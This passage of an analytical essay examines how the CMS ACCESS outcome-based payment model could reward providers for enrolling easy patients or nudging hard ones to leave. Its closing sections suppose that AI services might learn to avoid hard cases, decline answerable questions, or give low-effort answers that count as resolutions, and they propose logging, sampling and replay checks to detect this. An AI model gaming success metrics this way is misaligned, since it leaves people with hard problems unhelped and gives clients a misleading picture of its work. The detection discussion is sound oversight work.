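An organisation comfortably above the threshold has no fee-related reason to prefer easy patients unless they cost less to treat, but one struggling to reach it has a strong reason. CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions* says the threshold will rise with each year an organisation takes part. If it rose to 60%, each of the 20 harder patients in the example would add only about 0.4 of a fee. A higher threshold is meant to improve care, but it would also make hard patients less worth enrolling.

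### Rules that limit selection, and their gaps

CMS sets targets relative to each patient's starting point. A patient with high blood pressure counts as a success if the upper reading falls by 10 points or if blood pressure ends below 130/80. Someone who starts at 170 can therefore succeed by reaching 160, which gives providers less reason to avoid very ill patients than a single target for everyone would. The easiest cases may still be people who start just above 130/80, since someone at 132 needs to drop only a few points.

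A patient must also meet every target in the track, and the fee is the same however many conditions the patient has. For the heart and metabolic tracks, the targets cover blood pressure, cholesterol, weight and blood sugar. Suppose an organisation has an 80% chance of fixing each problem and a 95% chance of keeping each healthy measure healthy, and these chances are independent. A patient with one problem then has a 69% chance of meeting all four targets, and a patient with four problems has a 41% chance. The second patient needs more work for the same fee and is more likely to miss a target. CMS describes risk adjustment for the public directory of results, but not for the success rate that determines payment.

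A patient's starting measurement can be wrong, because some people have high blood pressure only at the doctor's and would appear to improve without treatment. CMS requires an average of at least three readings from a device that transmits them automatically. If later readings at home show that a patient accepted on a reported diagnosis never had high blood pressure, the patient leaves the model. The organisation keeps up to two months' pay if it reports this and none if it doesn't. CMS also requires a final measurement at the end of the year even if the patient reached the target earlier, so an organisation can't stop measuring after a good reading. Weight is easier to misreport, because patients may report it from their own scales.

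The organisation normally gets a lower fee for people whose measures are all on target when they enrol. In the heart and metabolic tracks, however, it gets the full first-year fee for such a person if another clinician referred them for the condition. A referred patient with well-controlled blood pressure is therefore very attractive, because the organisation only has to keep it controlled, which the patient might have managed without its help.

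CMS lets an organisation remove a patient only for limited reasons, such as a move out of its area, loss of Medicare eligibility or a documented loss of contact despite good-faith efforts. But patients can leave at any time after 90 days, and the success rate covers only completed care periods. An organisation could therefore encourage harder patients to leave by answering their messages slowly. If ten of the harder patients in the example left early, the expected rate would rise from 50% to 48/90, or 53.3%. The organisation would probably lose the rest of their fees, though CMS leaves the detailed terms to its agreements with participants.

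Organisations can't exclude a whole condition from a track, but CMS excludes many of the hardest patients, including people with severe heart failure or advanced dementia, those receiving palliative care, and frail people aged 81 or over. Organisations can propose further exclusions for CMS to approve. Some exclusions protect patients who need to see a doctor in person. In Hospice News' *CMS Adds New Chronic Condition Options to ACCESS Model* (2026), two leaders of a palliative-care organisation argue that patients whose needs are growing should leave ACCESS and receive more care in person. Such a transfer can be right for the patient and also improve the organisation's results.

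The widest gap is probably in marketing. The application rules impose no general duty to enrol every eligible person who asks, and organisations may advertise directly to patients. Counsel Health will recruit partly through the app for the Oura smart ring. Older people who wear a ring to track their sleep may be more willing than average to follow a health plan, but the partnership may just be a cheap way to find patients, and Counsel will also enrol people through its own app. In a post titled *Improving ACCESS to Technology-Supported Care with Outcome-Aligned Payments*, CMS officials Sutton and Shiff (2025) hope the model will encourage AI tools that identify people who might benefit from it. A company could use similar tools to identify people likely to reach their targets anyway.

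CMS will randomly assign about one in ten of the people who try to join a track to a control group, which keeps its usual Medicare care for the next 12 months. This is a good test of whether ACCESS improves the health of the people organisations recruit. If they recruit people who would have improved anyway, the control group should improve too. The comparison can't show whom organisations never approached. The payment formula doesn't take the control group into account, so an organisation can earn its full fee even if its patients do no better than they would with usual care.

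### The 2027 expansion and the first figures

In September 2026 CMS announced four more tracks, for heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, substance use disorders and quitting tobacco. They will start in spring 2027, according to *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027* (Vaidya, 2026). CMS will also extend payment for some pain conditions beyond the current 12 months. Mondaq's *CMS Expands ACCESS Model To Cover More Chronic Conditions* reports that health plans covering 165 million Americans have pledged to adopt similar payments, so any flaw in the design could spread well beyond Medicare.

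About 160 organisations were taking part by September. Most of the first 150 or so had never served Medicare patients when CMS accepted them in the spring, according to CMS's *MLN Connects Newsletter April 16 2026* (2026). These newcomers may at first be poor at predicting which older patients will succeed, which would limit their ability to select patients deliberately.

ArentFox Schiff's *CMS ACCESS Model Update* reports that CMS has set payment rates and targets for care periods up to the end of 2027, but CMS doesn't seem to have published any enrolment or outcome figures. NCPA's *CMS is spreading the word on ACCESS* (2026) reports that in November CMS was still sending people letters explaining the model. The first care periods can't end before July 2027, so it is too early to know how many patients met their targets or whether organisations chose easy patients.

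### How AI agents differ from human ones

There is no published field evidence that AI services avoid hard cases to increase their pay, but there also seem to be no studies that looked for this behavior and found none. The reasons to expect it are the incentives in these contracts, what human professionals have done under similar ones, and experiments in which models learned to decline questions they could have answered.

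The comparison with professionals is imperfect because the company collects the fee, not the AI model. The company could avoid hard queries through its decisions about where to advertise, when the model should hand a query over and how much computing to spend on it. The model could also learn to avoid them in training without anyone at the company intending it. A client who sees hard queries going unanswered may not be able to tell which of these happened, but can object either way.

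Avoidance should be easier to detect in software. A surgeon who decides not to offer an operation may leave no record, but a company can log every query its model receives and what the model did with it. The client can send the AI a random sample of queries, without letting it pass them to a person, and compare the results with its employees' work on another random sample. The client can also rerun a declined query on a different model. These checks depend on who holds the logs, since a provider that controls them could leave out embarrassing entries.

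Replaying a case works much better for a question about a refund policy than for chronic care. A client can check a second answer against the policy in minutes, but nobody can rerun a year of a patient's care. Even in customer service, a replay can test the answer but not the rest of the conversation, because the original customer is no longer there to reply.

Avoidance of hard cases by AI is more dangerous when several services use the same model, because they can all share the habit. Suppose five surgeons each have a 20% chance of refusing a certain kind of patient, and decide independently. The chance that all five refuse is about 1 in 3,000. If five AI services use the same model, and there is a 20% chance that it has learned to turn such patients away, there is a 20% chance that all five will. A patient refused by one service then can't get a second opinion from another. However, one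 correction can fix all five services, and the habit would be easier to detect because it would appear in thousands of logged cases, instead of the few dozen that a single surgeon sees.

An AI service with a very large caseload also has less reason than a small practice to refuse hard cases for fear of bad luck. But a new AI company with its first 80 Medicare patients is in much the same position as a small practice.

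Poor effort is the hardest form of avoidance to see in a log, because the service appears to have accepted the case. A model can answer a complicated billing complaint with a polite link to a general help page. If the customer leaves, that counts as a resolution under Fin's rules. A business can check by phoning a random sample of customers who left without replying and asking whether their problem was solved. It can also have someone other than the provider grade the answers to its hardest queries.
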